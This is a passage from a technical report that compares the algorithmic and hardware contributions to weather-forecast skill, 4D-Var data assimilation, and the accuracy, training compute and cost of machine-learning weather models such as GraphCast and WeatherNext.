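where E is the error, t is time and α is the rate at which the atmosphere amplifies small errors. S is the error that the model's own faults add per day, and E∞ is the level at which a forecast is no better than a random guess. A better starting state lowers E at the beginning, while a better model lowers S. Fitting the curve to each year's forecasts gives an estimate of both.

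Källén and Magnusson concluded that model improvements contributed most, that the starting state contributed a lot around 2000, and that more observations contributed less. They cautioned that their comparison misses the gain from having satellites at all, because all the ERA-Interim forecasts date from the satellite era, and that it covers only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics. According to Magnusson (2019), the same two researchers estimated in a fuller paper that the model and the starting state contributed about equally.

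The categories "model" and "starting state" do not separate the effects of computing power and algorithms. Model improvements include finer grids, which need bigger computers, and better descriptions of clouds, which may need hardly any extra computation. Computing power could have made a large contribution, because the cause least related to computers contributed least, but a large contribution from methods is equally possible.

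Frozen forecasts, which come from a fixed system, also correct for changes in how predictable the weather is. When ECMWF's operational scores stalled, the frozen forecasts' scores fell between mid-2011 and mid-2012. Thorpe and colleagues take this to mean that the atmosphere may have been harder to predict. The operational forecasts improved relative to the frozen ones over the same period.

Before ECMWF puts an upgrade into use, it runs the old and new versions side by side on the same weather. Simmons and Hollingsworth added up the measured effects of the upgrades from November 1997 to November 2000, and the total closely matched the actual fall in one-day errors. Most of the upgrades were changes of method, such as better use of satellite measurements and new treatments of clouds, radiation and the land surface. ECMWF made the horizontal grid much finer only at the end of the period. The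 trials show that the upgrades caused the improvement, but they don't measure how much extra computation each one needed.

ECMWF ran its forecasts on the same Cray computers from 2016 to 2022, but its *Forecast performance in 2020* reports that skill continued to rise, and credits new versions of the forecasting system introduced in June 2019 and June 2020. ECMWF was assessing its own upgrades, and the report doesn't separate out the effect of new observations. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with hardware accounting for more than 90% of the gain in accuracy.

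### What limited the forecasts

Bauer and colleagues name three areas that brought the largest gains in skill: the representation of physical processes such as clouds, ensemble forecasting, and the estimate of the starting state. They do not quantify the gains. The three areas differ considerably in how much computing power they need. An ensemble of 50 forecasts takes 50 times the computation of one, while descriptions of radiation and cloud droplets are limited mostly by scientists' understanding of the processes, according to the review.

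A lack of observations limited some forecasts. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that went badly wrong because it misplaced an atmospheric wave. They traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to what actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. This is a single case, and the experiment also removed any model faults in that region, so not all of the improvement is necessarily due to missing observations. Still, a faster computer would probably have produced much the same error from the same observations.

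This complicates the version of the compute-scarcity hypothesis that treats computing power as the binding constraint. Computing power was one of several limits on weather prediction, and some of the large gains came in areas where knowledge or data was scarcer than computing power.

### Four-dimensional variational assimilation

The starting state is where algorithms, hardware and observations are hardest to tell apart. Suppose the short earlier forecast used in data assimilation gives 20 degrees at some place, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 22, with a typical error of 2 degrees. The best estimate is the temperature x that minimises

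(x − 20)²/1² + (x − 22)²/2²

which is 20.4 degrees. It lies closer to the forecast because the forecast is more reliable here.

Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, does this for the whole atmosphere and over a period of several hours. The quantity to minimise, which *3D-Var and 4D-Var approaches to ocean data assimilation* gives for the ocean, has the same two parts:

J(x) = ½(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + ½(G(x) − y)ᵀR⁻¹(G(x) − y)

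Here x is the state at the start of the period, with a value for every variable at every grid point. The earlier forecast is x_b and the observations are y. The matrices B and R contain the typical errors of the forecast and of the observations. G runs the weather model from the starting state to the time of each observation and calculates what the instrument should have measured.

G makes the method powerful. If a thermometer reads unexpectedly warm three hours into the period and the wind is blowing at 10 metres per second, the warm air was 108 km upwind at the start. 4D-Var therefore raises the starting temperature there, even if nobody measured the temperature at that spot. Older methods would have adjusted the temperature around the thermometer.

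G also makes the method slow. Reducing J requires calculating how it responds to each of millions of starting values, and changing them one at a time would take millions of model runs. A companion program, the adjoint model, calculates all the responses in a single run by working backwards in time from the mismatches with the observations. But the computer still has to go forwards and backwards through the period many times before J stops falling, and the forecast can't start until this is finished.

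According to *Incremental 4D-Var convergence study*, ECMWF uses the method as Le Dimet and Talagrand described it in 1986. Eight years later it was still too slow. Courtier, Thépaut and Hollingsworth (1994), in *A strategy for operational implementation of 4D-Var, using an incremental approach*, estimated that ECMWF needed to cut the computation by a factor of ten. They considered preconditioning, which reduces the number of iterations as it does for conjugate gradients, and thought it unlikely to save that much. They proposed to split the work instead:

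1. Run the full model on the fine grid and compute its mismatch with the observations.
2. Find the correction to the starting state that best removes the mismatch, using a simplified model on a coarse grid.
3. Add the correction to the fine-grid state, and repeat if necessary.

In the early 2000s ECMWF compared its forecasts with observations on a 40 km grid but searched for the correction on a grid of about 120 km. If work grows with the cube of the resolution, each iteration on the coarser grid took about 27 times less work, before counting the savings from simpler physics. Multigrid divides the work between fine and coarse grids in much the same way.

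The shortcut reduced accuracy somewhat. Rabier (2000) reports that 4D-Var did worse with relatively long periods of observations, partly because the simplified models matched the full model poorly. The team chose a six-hour period for the first operational version, which ECMWF introduced in November 1997 after more than ten years of development. According to *ECMWF's 4D-Var data assimilation system*, the group that wrote the code grew from two people to about ten, and the head of the data division became deeply involved only after convincing results in 1991 and 1992.

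### Dividing the credit for 4D-Var

Lawless attributes the adoption of 4D-Var to the incremental approach "together with increasing computing power", and both were probably necessary. At a hundredfold per decade, ECMWF's computers became about 160 times faster between 1986 and 1997, and the incremental approach's tenfold saving in computation would not have been enough without that growth. If ECMWF had instead waited for computers another ten times faster, 4D-Var would have been delayed by about five years, from 1997 to perhaps 2002. The delay might well have been longer, since the forecast model would also have used some of the extra computing power.

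When a gain requires both a better algorithm and faster hardware, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Adding the algorithm to a 1986 machine first gives all the credit to hardware, because nothing improves until the faster hardware arrives, while adding the hardware first gives all the credit to the algorithm. The regression on NOAA's data is closer to the first approach, since it counts a method introduced with a bigger computer as part of the computer's effect. Frozen-system studies count 4D-Var as an improvement in the starting state, which could be credited to either algorithms or hardware.

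Part of the gain may be due to observations. Weather satellites had been measuring the southern hemisphere for years before forecasts there improved quickly, and Bauer and colleagues attribute the catching up with the northern hemisphere to variational methods that could use the data. The full four-dimensional version, 4D-Var, wasn't essential. The Met Office adopted it only in 2004, but by 2001 its errors for the southern hemisphere were already much smaller than ECMWF's had been four years earlier. It had reported benefits from a three-dimensional version, which leaves out the model runs and so needs far less computation, and from using the satellites' raw measurements directly. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better use of the data and not from the most computationally demanding method.

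The history of 4D-Var fits two explanations. The method was known before computers were powerful enough to use it, as Hanson's account predicts. Researchers at one of the best-equipped centres in the world also found a way to cut the computation tenfold because they were short of computing power, as the binding-constraint version of the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

### Speedup factors and shares of skill

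The algorithmic share of 11% to 20% for ECMWF's 9 km forecast is a share of a speedup, meaning how much faster the same forecast runs. The 73% to 94% for computing power at NOAA is a share of an improvement in accuracy, which also depends on observations, knowledge of physics and how predictable the atmosphere is. The two percentages are therefore not parts of the same total. For example, a new description of clouds that improves forecasts with the same amount of computation has a speedup factor of exactly 1, so it doesn't count toward the algorithmic share at ECMWF.

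An improvement in method can be expressed as an equivalent increase in computing power. If ten times as much computing power cuts the three-day error by a third of a degree, then a method that cuts it by half a degree is equivalent to a computer 33 times faster. The result is extremely sensitive to how much a tenfold increase in computing power is assumed to reduce the error, as the table shows for the estimates of Thompson and colleagues.

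| Gain per tenfold computing power | Where the estimate comes from | Computing power worth half a degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33°F | Three-day forecasts, main regression | 33 times |
| 0.21°F | Three-day forecasts, changes only | 220 times |
| 0.09°F | Four-day forecasts, changes only (not significant) | 360,000 times |

A given improvement in method is equivalent to a larger speedup when extra computing power does less to improve forecasts. A very large algorithmic speedup in forecasting could therefore mean that the method was much better or that extra hardware barely helped by then.

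The two measures would agree if the error fell linearly with the logarithm of computing power and nothing else mattered. A 31-fold speedup would then reduce the error by half a degree, or about 18% of the 2.8-degree improvement since 1972, which is close to the algorithmic share of 16% for the same speedup. The agreement is almost automatic, because both calculations divide logarithms of similar size. The linear trend can't continue indefinitely. It reaches zero error at about 10²⁴ flops per second, whereas Bauer and colleagues put the limit for accurate forecasts of severe weather at one to two weeks, because small errors grow until they overwhelm the forecast.

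## Machine-learning weather models: training cost and forecast accuracy

Physics-based forecasts took decades of faster computers and better methods to reach their present accuracy. Since 2022, several groups have beaten ECMWF's forecasts with neural networks that run on one to four chips and don't solve the equations of the atmosphere. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's predictions from examples of past weather come close to what happened next.

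### One step of a machine-learning forecast

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, computes the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. It then repeats the calculation with its own output as the current state, and 40 rounds give a ten-day forecast. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, spaced 0.25° apart (28 km at the equator). Five of the values describe the surface, and the rest give six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 37 pressure levels.

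*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) computes each forecast step in three stages. An encoder moves the data from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. Sixteen network layers then pass information along the links between nodes, and a decoder turns the result into a change in the weather at each grid point. Some links join near neighbours, while others come from coarser versions of the mesh and are up to about 7,000 km long. The long links carry information across the globe in a few passes, much as coarse grids do in multigrid methods.

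The training data were 39 years of ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF. The training program minimised the average squared difference between the predicted state and the ERA5 state. It gradually lengthened the forecasts from one step to 12 steps (three days) so that the network also learned to limit errors that build up from step to step.

GraphCast's time step is six hours, about 50 times longer than that of ECMWF's 9 km model, because the network learns to predict the net change over that period instead of following air and waves as they move.

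Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses even longer steps where it can. It combines four networks, trained for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, to make each forecast in as few steps as possible, because errors can accumulate with each step. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps instead of the 28 that a six-hour network would need. A 23-hour forecast takes three six-hour steps, one three-hour step and two one-hour steps.

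### Single forecasts and ensembles

A network trained on squared error tends to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 18 or 22 degrees, with equal probability. A forecast of 20 always has a squared error of 4. A forecast of 18 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. Training therefore pushes the network towards 20, even though the temperature won't be 20. On a weather map, the same effect turns a storm whose position is uncertain into a wide, weak one.

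GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are deterministic and give one forecast for each starting state. A probabilistic model gives a different plausible forecast each time it runs, and many runs make an ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) built one, GenCast, as a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, GenCast starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible next state, using the two previous states as a guide. The forecasts differ because each run starts from different noise.

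This is slow, because the network has to run many times per step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, replaced it with a method that needs only one run. They feed 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network, and each draw alters the whole calculation slightly. Their training score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an actual outcome y, it is

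½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better, and the second term lowers the score when the forecasts differ from each other. In the example above, two forecasts of 20 degrees always score 2, while two forecasts drawn at random from 18 and 22 score 1 on average. The network therefore scores better by producing realistic alternatives than by producing their average. The network makes a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, even though it is larger and takes twice as many steps. Google's WeatherNext 2 uses this method.

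Running a deterministic network from slightly different starting states would produce an ensemble with less compute. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, but the ensemble beat ECMWF's on only 27% of the measures they used, and its members were too similar to each other.

### Training hardware and training compute

The table lists the main models. Its figures come from the developers' papers, except for the sizes of Aurora and AIFS, which come from a comparison in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips, and the V100 is an NVIDIA graphics processor from 2017.

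| Model | Developer | Grid | Parameters | Training | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | Huawei | 0.25° | 256 million in four networks | 192 V100s for 16 days per network | 1.4 seconds on one GPU, apparently for one step |
| GraphCast (2022) | Google DeepMind | 0.25° | 37 million | 32 TPU v4s for about four weeks | 10 days in under a minute on one TPU v4 |
| GenCast (2023) | Google DeepMind | 0.25° | 57 million | – | 15 days in 8 minutes on one TPU v5 |
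| Aurora (2024) | Microsoft | 0.25° | 1.3 billion | – | – |
| AIFS (2024) | ECMWF | about 0.25° | 255 million | – | – |
| WeatherNext 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | 0.25° | four networks of 180 million | 490 TPU-days per network | 15 days in just under a minute on one TPU v5p |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | Google | 0.1° for surface quantities, 0.25° above | – | 13.7 chip-years for two networks | 15 days in 6.3 minutes on four TPU v5ps |

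Training compute is the number of chips times their peak speed, the training time in seconds and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the program reaches. A TPU v4 can do 2.75 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit flops per second, so for GraphCast the maximum is

32 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 2.4 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²² flops

Assuming one-third utilisation, this comes to about 7 × 10²¹ flops. The real figure may well be lower, because Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast uses its hardware inefficiently.

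Developers of the current frontier language models do not publish their training compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the largest models have almost certainly passed. Training a language model above that threshold takes at least 14,000 times as much compute as training GraphCast did.

The same calculation for WeatherNext 3 gives roughly 2 × 10²³ flops, about 30 times the figure for GraphCast. It assumes 2.3 × 10¹⁵ flops per second for the TPU7x chips that did most of the training. The total is still some 400 times below the legal threshold.

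More training compute did not always mean a better model. At equal utilisation, Pangu-Weather's four networks took about six times as much compute as GraphCast. Yet GraphCast was more accurate on 99.2% of the 252 measures that Lam and colleagues took from the Pangu-Weather paper. Both networks learned from the same 39 years of ERA5, so most of this difference must come from the design of the network and the training method. (Bi and colleagues also stopped training before their networks had fully converged, because they had used up their computing budget.)

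Researchers with much smaller budgets have also built competitive models. *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its deterministic model beat the best physics-based baseline by 9.6% at a lead time of 24 hours. The model trained in less than 3.5 days on one NVIDIA A100, using over 200 times less compute than GraphCast at equal utilisation. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes an ensemble model trained on at most two A40s, older and slower chips than those in the largest clusters. *LaDCast* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter ensemble model whose main network trained in 5.3 days on one H100. However, LaDCast's 1.5° grid has 36 times fewer points than GraphCast's, so their training times aren't directly comparable.

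The final training run is only part of the compute used to develop a model. Yu and colleagues used over 430,000 GPU-hours to compare five models at various sizes, about 20 times the chip-hours of GraphCast's training. The published figures for individual models leave out such experiments.

### Accuracy against physics-based forecasts

ECMWF's best-known physics-based forecasts are HRES, a single high-resolution forecast, and ENS, an ensemble of 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast. The table compares the networks with both, using root-mean-square error for the deterministic models and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for GenCast and WeatherNext 3.

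| Model | Compared with | Quantity | Lead time | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | ECMWF's physics-based model | 500 hPa height | 5 days | 11% |
| GraphCast | HRES | 500 hPa height | up to 10 days | 7–14% |
| GenCast | ENS | Surface quantities, and temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere | up to 3–5 days | often 10–30% |
| WeatherNext 3 | ENS | Temperature at weather stations | first days | up to 40% |
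| WeatherNext 3 | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Rain, measured by US radar | first days | up to 30% |
| WeatherNext 3 | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Rain, measured by gauges | first days | up to 10% |

Bi and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather's five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height had an error equivalent to 30 metres, compared with 34 metres for ECMWF's model. They found that for every quantity, Pangu-Weather's forecasts reached a given error more than 12 hours later than ECMWF's, and for humidity more than 24 hours later. They appear to have scored both models against ERA5, which favours Pangu-Weather because it starts from ERA5. ECMWF's operational forecasts start from a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere, so they have an error against ERA5 even at hour zero.

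Lam and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring HRES against its own starting states. They also started GraphCast at times of day when its input included no later observations than HRES's did. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, pressure level and lead time. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, which had the lowest weight in GraphCast's training. With the two highest levels removed, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

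Price and colleagues used a similar design to compare GenCast's forecasts for 2019 with those of ENS. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model improves upper-air forecasts by about 5% over WeatherNext 2, equivalent to six hours of lead time. WeatherNext 2 is a little over a year older, and forecasts would have gained about three hours in that time at the historical rate of one day per decade, so progress was roughly twice as fast as usual. WeatherNext 3 was also about 10% better than ECMWF's ensemble version of AIFS on upper-air quantities in the first forecast week. This comparison is less secure because it covers only six weeks, from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Each model was also scored against a slightly different estimate of the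 true weather, which particularly affected the results for surface quantities.

These results are more convincing than most claims for machine-learned PDE solvers because the weather models were compared with the strongest operational forecasts rather than a weak baseline. However, the models' developers did nearly all of the scoring.

Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center lists Google DeepMind's model among the best-performing aids for predicting the track and strength of storms, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The article also cites a DeepMind paper in which the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

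### Smoothed fields

GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times, as expected from training on squared error. Blurring can reduce a forecast's measured error, because a blurred map has a lower average error than a sharp map with a storm in slightly the wrong place. Lam and colleagues tested whether this explained GraphCast's advantage over HRES by applying the best possible blurring filter to both models. GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of the combinations, so blurring explains little of its advantage on this score.

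Blurring causes errors in quantities calculated from the forecasts. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or the west, the average wind vector is zero, but the wind speed will be 10 metres per second either way. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast strongly underestimates wind speed for this reason. GenCast has almost no such bias, and its individual forecasts are as sharp as real weather maps even 15 days ahead.

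Training on CRPS brought back a milder version of the problem. CRPS is calculated separately for each place and time, so a network can score well even if the values on a map don't fit together. Rasp and colleagues show that WeatherNext 3's internal mesh leaves faint hexagonal patterns in its rain maps. Its forecasts for weather stations jump at the boundaries between six-hour steps, and a single ensemble member can be too warm or too cold over the whole globe. These faults mostly disappear from the ensemble's median and probabilities, which are what most users need, but they would matter to someone who feeds individual members into another model, for example to simulate a flood.

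### Extreme weather

It is harder to say how well the networks forecast extremes. Price and colleagues considered heat that occurs about once in seven years, and assumed that preparing for it costs one-twentieth of the damage it would otherwise do. Under that assumption, GenCast's next-day forecasts of such heat were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ENS.

However, a heatwave that comes once in seven years occurs about six times at each place in GenCast's 40 years of training data. This test is therefore weak evidence of how GenCast handles record-breaking weather, which has no local examples in that data. A physics-based model should have an advantage there, because its equations still hold at temperatures that nobody has recorded. FedScoop, reporting on the US National Weather Service, likewise notes that its sources see promise in machine learning, though the technology's use "can be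 limited in extreme weather situations".

Results for tropical cyclones are better, at least for their tracks. GraphCast's track errors were significantly smaller than those of HRES at lead times from 18 hours to 4.75 days. A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale flow around it, which has many examples in the training data, while its strength depends on much smaller features. WeatherNext 3 forecasts strength slightly better than WeatherNext 2 on average, but its ensemble members vary too little, so the ensemble understates the uncertainty in how strong a storm will become.

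### Quantities that the models do not forecast

A weather service needs many more quantities than the early networks produced. Bi and colleagues count 1,039 values in ERA5 for each point and hour, of which Pangu-Weather forecasts 69 and GraphCast 227. Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain. GraphCast and GenCast do, but their developers left rain out of the main scores because the ERA5 rainfall data are unreliable.

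WeatherNext 3 fills several of these gaps. It forecasts hourly rain, cloud cover and sunlight, and its surface grid has a spacing of 0.1°, the same as ENS. It was also trained on satellite-based estimates of rain and on weather-station measurements of temperature and humidity near the ground. The 30% and 40% improvements in the table above are largely due to this extra data and the finer grid. Google does not release the model's forecasts of one new quantity, the direct sunlight that would reach the ground under a clear sky, because they are so poor. Above the surface, the model still has only 13 levels on a 0.25° grid, compared with 137 layers in ECMWF's physics-based model.

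### Operational use in late 2026

Several national and international centres now run machine-learning models every day, and all of them have kept their physics-based models.

| Centre | Machine-learning models | What runs beside them |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS and its ensemble version | Physics-based model and ensemble, 4D-Var |
| US National Weather Service | AIGFS (single forecast), AIGEFS (ensemble), Hybrid-GEFS (combined with a physics-based model) | Physics-based models |
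| US National Hurricane Center | Google DeepMind's model, and those of ECMWF and the National Weather Service | Physics-based and statistical models, combined by forecasters |
| UK Met Office | WeatherNext 3 under experimental assessment, FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute | Physics-based model for forecasts and severe weather warnings |

ECMWF upgraded both its machine-learning AIFS ensemble and its physics-based model on 12 May 2026. Communications of the ACM's *Advancements in Weather Prediction* describes the two kinds of model as running in parallel. The 50 perturbed members of the AIFS ensemble start from the same states as the physics-based ensemble. In the same article, the climatologist Jerald Brotzge says machine-learning models are not yet as robust as physics-based ones across the board.

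The National Hurricane Center began using machine-learning models in June 2025 and added the DeepMind model to some of its combined forecasts in 2026. Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists still decide how much weight to give each one. Because DeepMind's model is fast, it can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

The Met Office is the most cautious of the four. Its *Exploring future forecasting* describes machine learning as a complement to physics-based models, not a replacement. The Met Office has also just finished a large expansion of its computing power, which lets it run more detailed simulations and use more observations. It would have had less reason to expand if it expected neural networks to replace physics-based models soon.

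ECMWF's machine-learning forecasts still start from states that its supercomputer computes with 4D-Var. In *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026), ECMWF announced real-time tests of AI-DOP, a network that makes forecasts directly from observations. Until such a system matches those that start from 4D-Var, the networks will replace only the forecasting part of the computation.

### The cost ratio per forecast

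Lam and colleagues say that HRES takes about an hour to produce a ten-day forecast, and Bi and colleagues say that such forecasts use hundreds of nodes. A node is one server in a supercomputer, and ECMWF's current machine has about 8,000 of them. If HRES uses 300 nodes, a forecast takes 18,000 node-minutes. GraphCast takes less than one minute on one chip, so the ratio of node-minutes to chip-minutes is about 18,000. This is consistent with Bi and colleagues' claim that Pangu-Weather is more than 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's model.

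This ratio treats a node and a chip as equal, but a TPU v4's peak speed is about 85 times the rated speed of one of ECMWF's nodes. In rated flops, GraphCast's advantage is only about 210-fold. The remaining factor of 85 is mostly a hardware gain, since it comes from a faster chip doing 16-bit arithmetic. Rated flops are also an imperfect measure, because a 16-bit operation is much simpler than a 64-bit one and weather codes reach only a small fraction of their computer's rated speed.

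Both ratios are upper estimates because HRES does more work than GraphCast. Its grid is 2.5 times finer in each direction, which takes about 16 times as much computation if computation grows with the cube of resolution. HRES also computes 137 layers, compared with GraphCast's 37 levels, and many more quantities. The table corrects only for the difference in grid. Its last row compares WeatherNext 3 with a 15-day physics-based forecast that uses the same 300 nodes for an hour and a half.

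| Comparison | Node-minutes per chip-minute | Ratio in rated flops |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast and HRES as they are | 18,000 | 210 |
| GraphCast and a physics-based model with a 0.25° grid | 1,150 | 14 |
| WeatherNext 3 and a 15-day physics-based forecast with a 0.1° grid | 1,070 | 8 |

The number of nodes is a guess, and all six ratios would change in proportion to it. But the last row doesn't depend on a surface-grid correction, and it shows how quickly the advantage shrinks when a network has to produce more of what a weather service needs. WeatherNext 3 takes 25 chip-minutes per forecast, over 25 times as many as WeatherNext 2 on the same kind of chip.

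The right row depends on what the forecast is for. GraphCast beats the full 0.1° HRES on most of the quantities tested, so for someone who needs only those quantities at 0.25°, the gain is closer to 210 than to 14. That would be larger than the 31-fold gain from all the methods ECMWF adopted between 1979 and 2021. GraphCast doesn't produce local wind gusts or hourly cloud cover, so the ratio doesn't apply for someone who needs those.

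The ratios also exclude training. In rated flops, training GraphCast took as much computation as about 6,000 HRES forecasts. A centre that runs 51 forecasts twice a day makes that many in two months, so it would recover the training compute quickly. A research group that makes a few hundred forecasts a year would need decades, unless it used a network that somebody else had already trained.

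## What machine-learning weather models inherit, and what more compute adds

GraphCast trained on 32 chips for about four weeks, which is very little compute by the standards of language models. That doesn't include the supercomputer time ECMWF used to reconstruct the 39 years of weather GraphCast learned from, or the supercomputer time needed to run 4D-Var, which computes the starting state of the atmosphere for each real-time forecast.

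### How ECMWF made ERA5

ERA5 gives the hourly state of the atmosphere from January 1940 onwards, on a grid of about 31 km with 137 levels, according to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*. ECMWF produced all of it with the 2016 operational version of its forecasting system.

The system works through the past in 12-hour windows. A short forecast from the previous window gives a first estimate, and 4D-Var adjusts it to fit the observations. Ten more 4D-Var analyses on a 63 km grid show how uncertain the first estimate is. Windows must run in order because each needs the result of the one before, so ECMWF split the historical period into ten-year streams and ran the streams in parallel. The output was about 9 petabytes (ECMWF, 2017).

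Most global machine-learning models train on ERA5, partly because a single, unchanging system produced it. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) contrasts this consistency with the analyses used to start daily forecasts, which change with each system upgrade. ERA5 stays close to observations where they are plentiful, but elsewhere it is mostly a short forecast from ECMWF's model, so a network trained on it partly learns to imitate that model. Networks can still forecast more accurately than the model, probably because the observations in each assimilation window pull ERA5 back towards the real weather.

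ERA5 arrives too late for daily forecasting. The preliminary version runs five days behind real time and the final version two to three months behind (ECMWF). ERA5 also uses observations made after the time it describes, up to 12 hours later for the 09:00 state (*HealDA*, 2026). Real-time forecasts therefore usually start from ECMWF's operational analysis, which has a 9 km grid. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) notes that this puts the networks at a disadvantage because they were trained on ERA5.

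### The compute behind the training data

ERA5's specifications allow a rough estimate of the computation it required, measured here in rated flops (a machine's rated speed multiplied by its running time). If ECMWF's 9 km HRES forecast uses 300 nodes for an hour, a ten-day forecast takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ rated flops. ERA5's grid has one-twelfth as many columns, and its 12-minute time step is more than one and a half times as long, so each forecast day takes about one-twentieth as much computation.

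Analysing a day takes much more computation than forecasting it, because 4D-Var goes through each window many times. The estimate assumes 10 to 100 times as much. The ten 63 km analyses add about 1.5 times as much again, if they repeat the calculation equally often. On these assumptions, 39 years of ERA5 took between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²² rated flops, or roughly one to twelve weeks on the Cray computers that ECMWF installed in 2016.

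ERA5 also depended on decades of research into the forecasting system. The Cray XC-30 that ECMWF ran before 2016 had a peak speed of 3.4 × 10¹⁵ flops per second, 21 million times that of the Cray-1A (ECMWF). If computing speed grows a hundredfold per decade, a centre's computing to date equals about 2.2 years of work on its latest machine. ECMWF's total up to 2016 was therefore at most about 2.3 × 10²³ rated flops. Treiber gives research a half share of the current computer. If the same share applied to the earlier total, research used about 1.2 × 10²³ flops.

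| One-off computation | Rated flops | Relative to training GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Training GraphCast | 2.1 × 10²² | 1 |
| Producing 39 years of ERA5 | 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²² | 0.3 to 3 |
| ECMWF's research computing, 1978–2016 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 |

Counting the inherited compute makes GraphCast's total six to nine times larger, but the new total is still small by recent standards. Training WeatherNext 3 in 2026 took several times more rated flops than ECMWF's research computing over those 38 years, although WeatherNext 3's chips did simpler 16-bit arithmetic. Weather prediction had a lot of compute compared with other fields, but computers were slow at the time.

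The table also leaves out other weather centres, and it excludes satellites, balloons and weather stations because they are not compute, although they are expensive.

Whether to count training and past research depends on the question. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) estimates that training took about 2,900 kWh for GraphCast, 62,000 kWh for Pangu-Weather and 37 kWh for Keisler's early 2022 model, which trained for 5.5 days on one A100. Over a year of four forecasts a day, training accounts for more than 99% of the energy that each system uses. But physics-based models also need one-off tuning and development, according to the roadmap. ECMWF's past research counts on both sides when comparing the resources needed to run the systems, but it is part of what the networks inherited when explaining why they succeeded.

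### The compute behind each forecast

The daily analysis changes the comparison much more than ERA5 does. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast with about 210 times fewer rated flops than HRES, but both need an analysis to start from. If 4D-Var again takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as a forecast of the same length, a 12-hour analysis on the 9 km grid takes 0.5 to 5 times as much as a ten-day HRES forecast, which counts as 1 in the table.

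| What is counted | Physics-based | GraphCast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 1 | 0.005 | 210 |
| One forecast and its analysis | 1.5 to 6 | 0.5 to 5 | 3 to 1.2 |
| 51 forecasts and one analysis | 51.5 to 56 | 0.7 to 5.2 | 70 to 11 |

For a single forecast, counting the computation for the analysis removes nearly all of the gain. As with the new solver in the fusion code M3D, speeding up one part of a calculation can save no more than the time that part took. The gain remains large for an ensemble, which reuses one analysis many times, though a real ensemble needs extra computation to produce its slightly different starting states.

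### Learning the analysis from observations

A neural network can also replace 4D-Var. HealDA turns observations into a global analysis, from which an existing machine-learning model can start its forecast. Training took about 1,600 GPU-hours on eight H100s. One H100 produces an analysis in 70 milliseconds, or in under a second including loading and preparing the data. With an analysis that fast, most of the 210-fold gain would remain even for a single forecast.

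Speed alone does not make a forecast accurate, because errors in the starting state grow as the forecast runs. The HealDA paper focuses on how much these initial errors matter. HealDA also learned to produce analyses by imitating ERA5, so it still depends on a supercomputer for its training data, though not for the daily forecast.

ECMWF's AI-DOP, which is still in testing, goes further and does without a separate analysis.

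### Longer training and larger networks

If machine-learning models succeed because training on inherited data takes little compute, it matters how much they would gain from more compute. Three studies from 2026 examine this. They score networks by their loss, the average squared difference between a six-hour forecast and ERA5, after scaling each quantity by how much it normally varies. The usual forecast error is the square root of the loss, so halving the loss cuts the error by about 29%.

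Yu and colleagues trained versions of five published networks on ERA5 from 1979 to 2020 and tested them on 2021. For each design they fitted

loss = α × D^(−β)

where D is the amount of data the network has processed, counting repeats, so a larger D means longer training and not necessarily more distinct weather. The exponent β shows how quickly the loss falls.

| Network | β | Fall in loss from tenfold longer training | Share of an H100's peak speed |
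|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 times | 37% |
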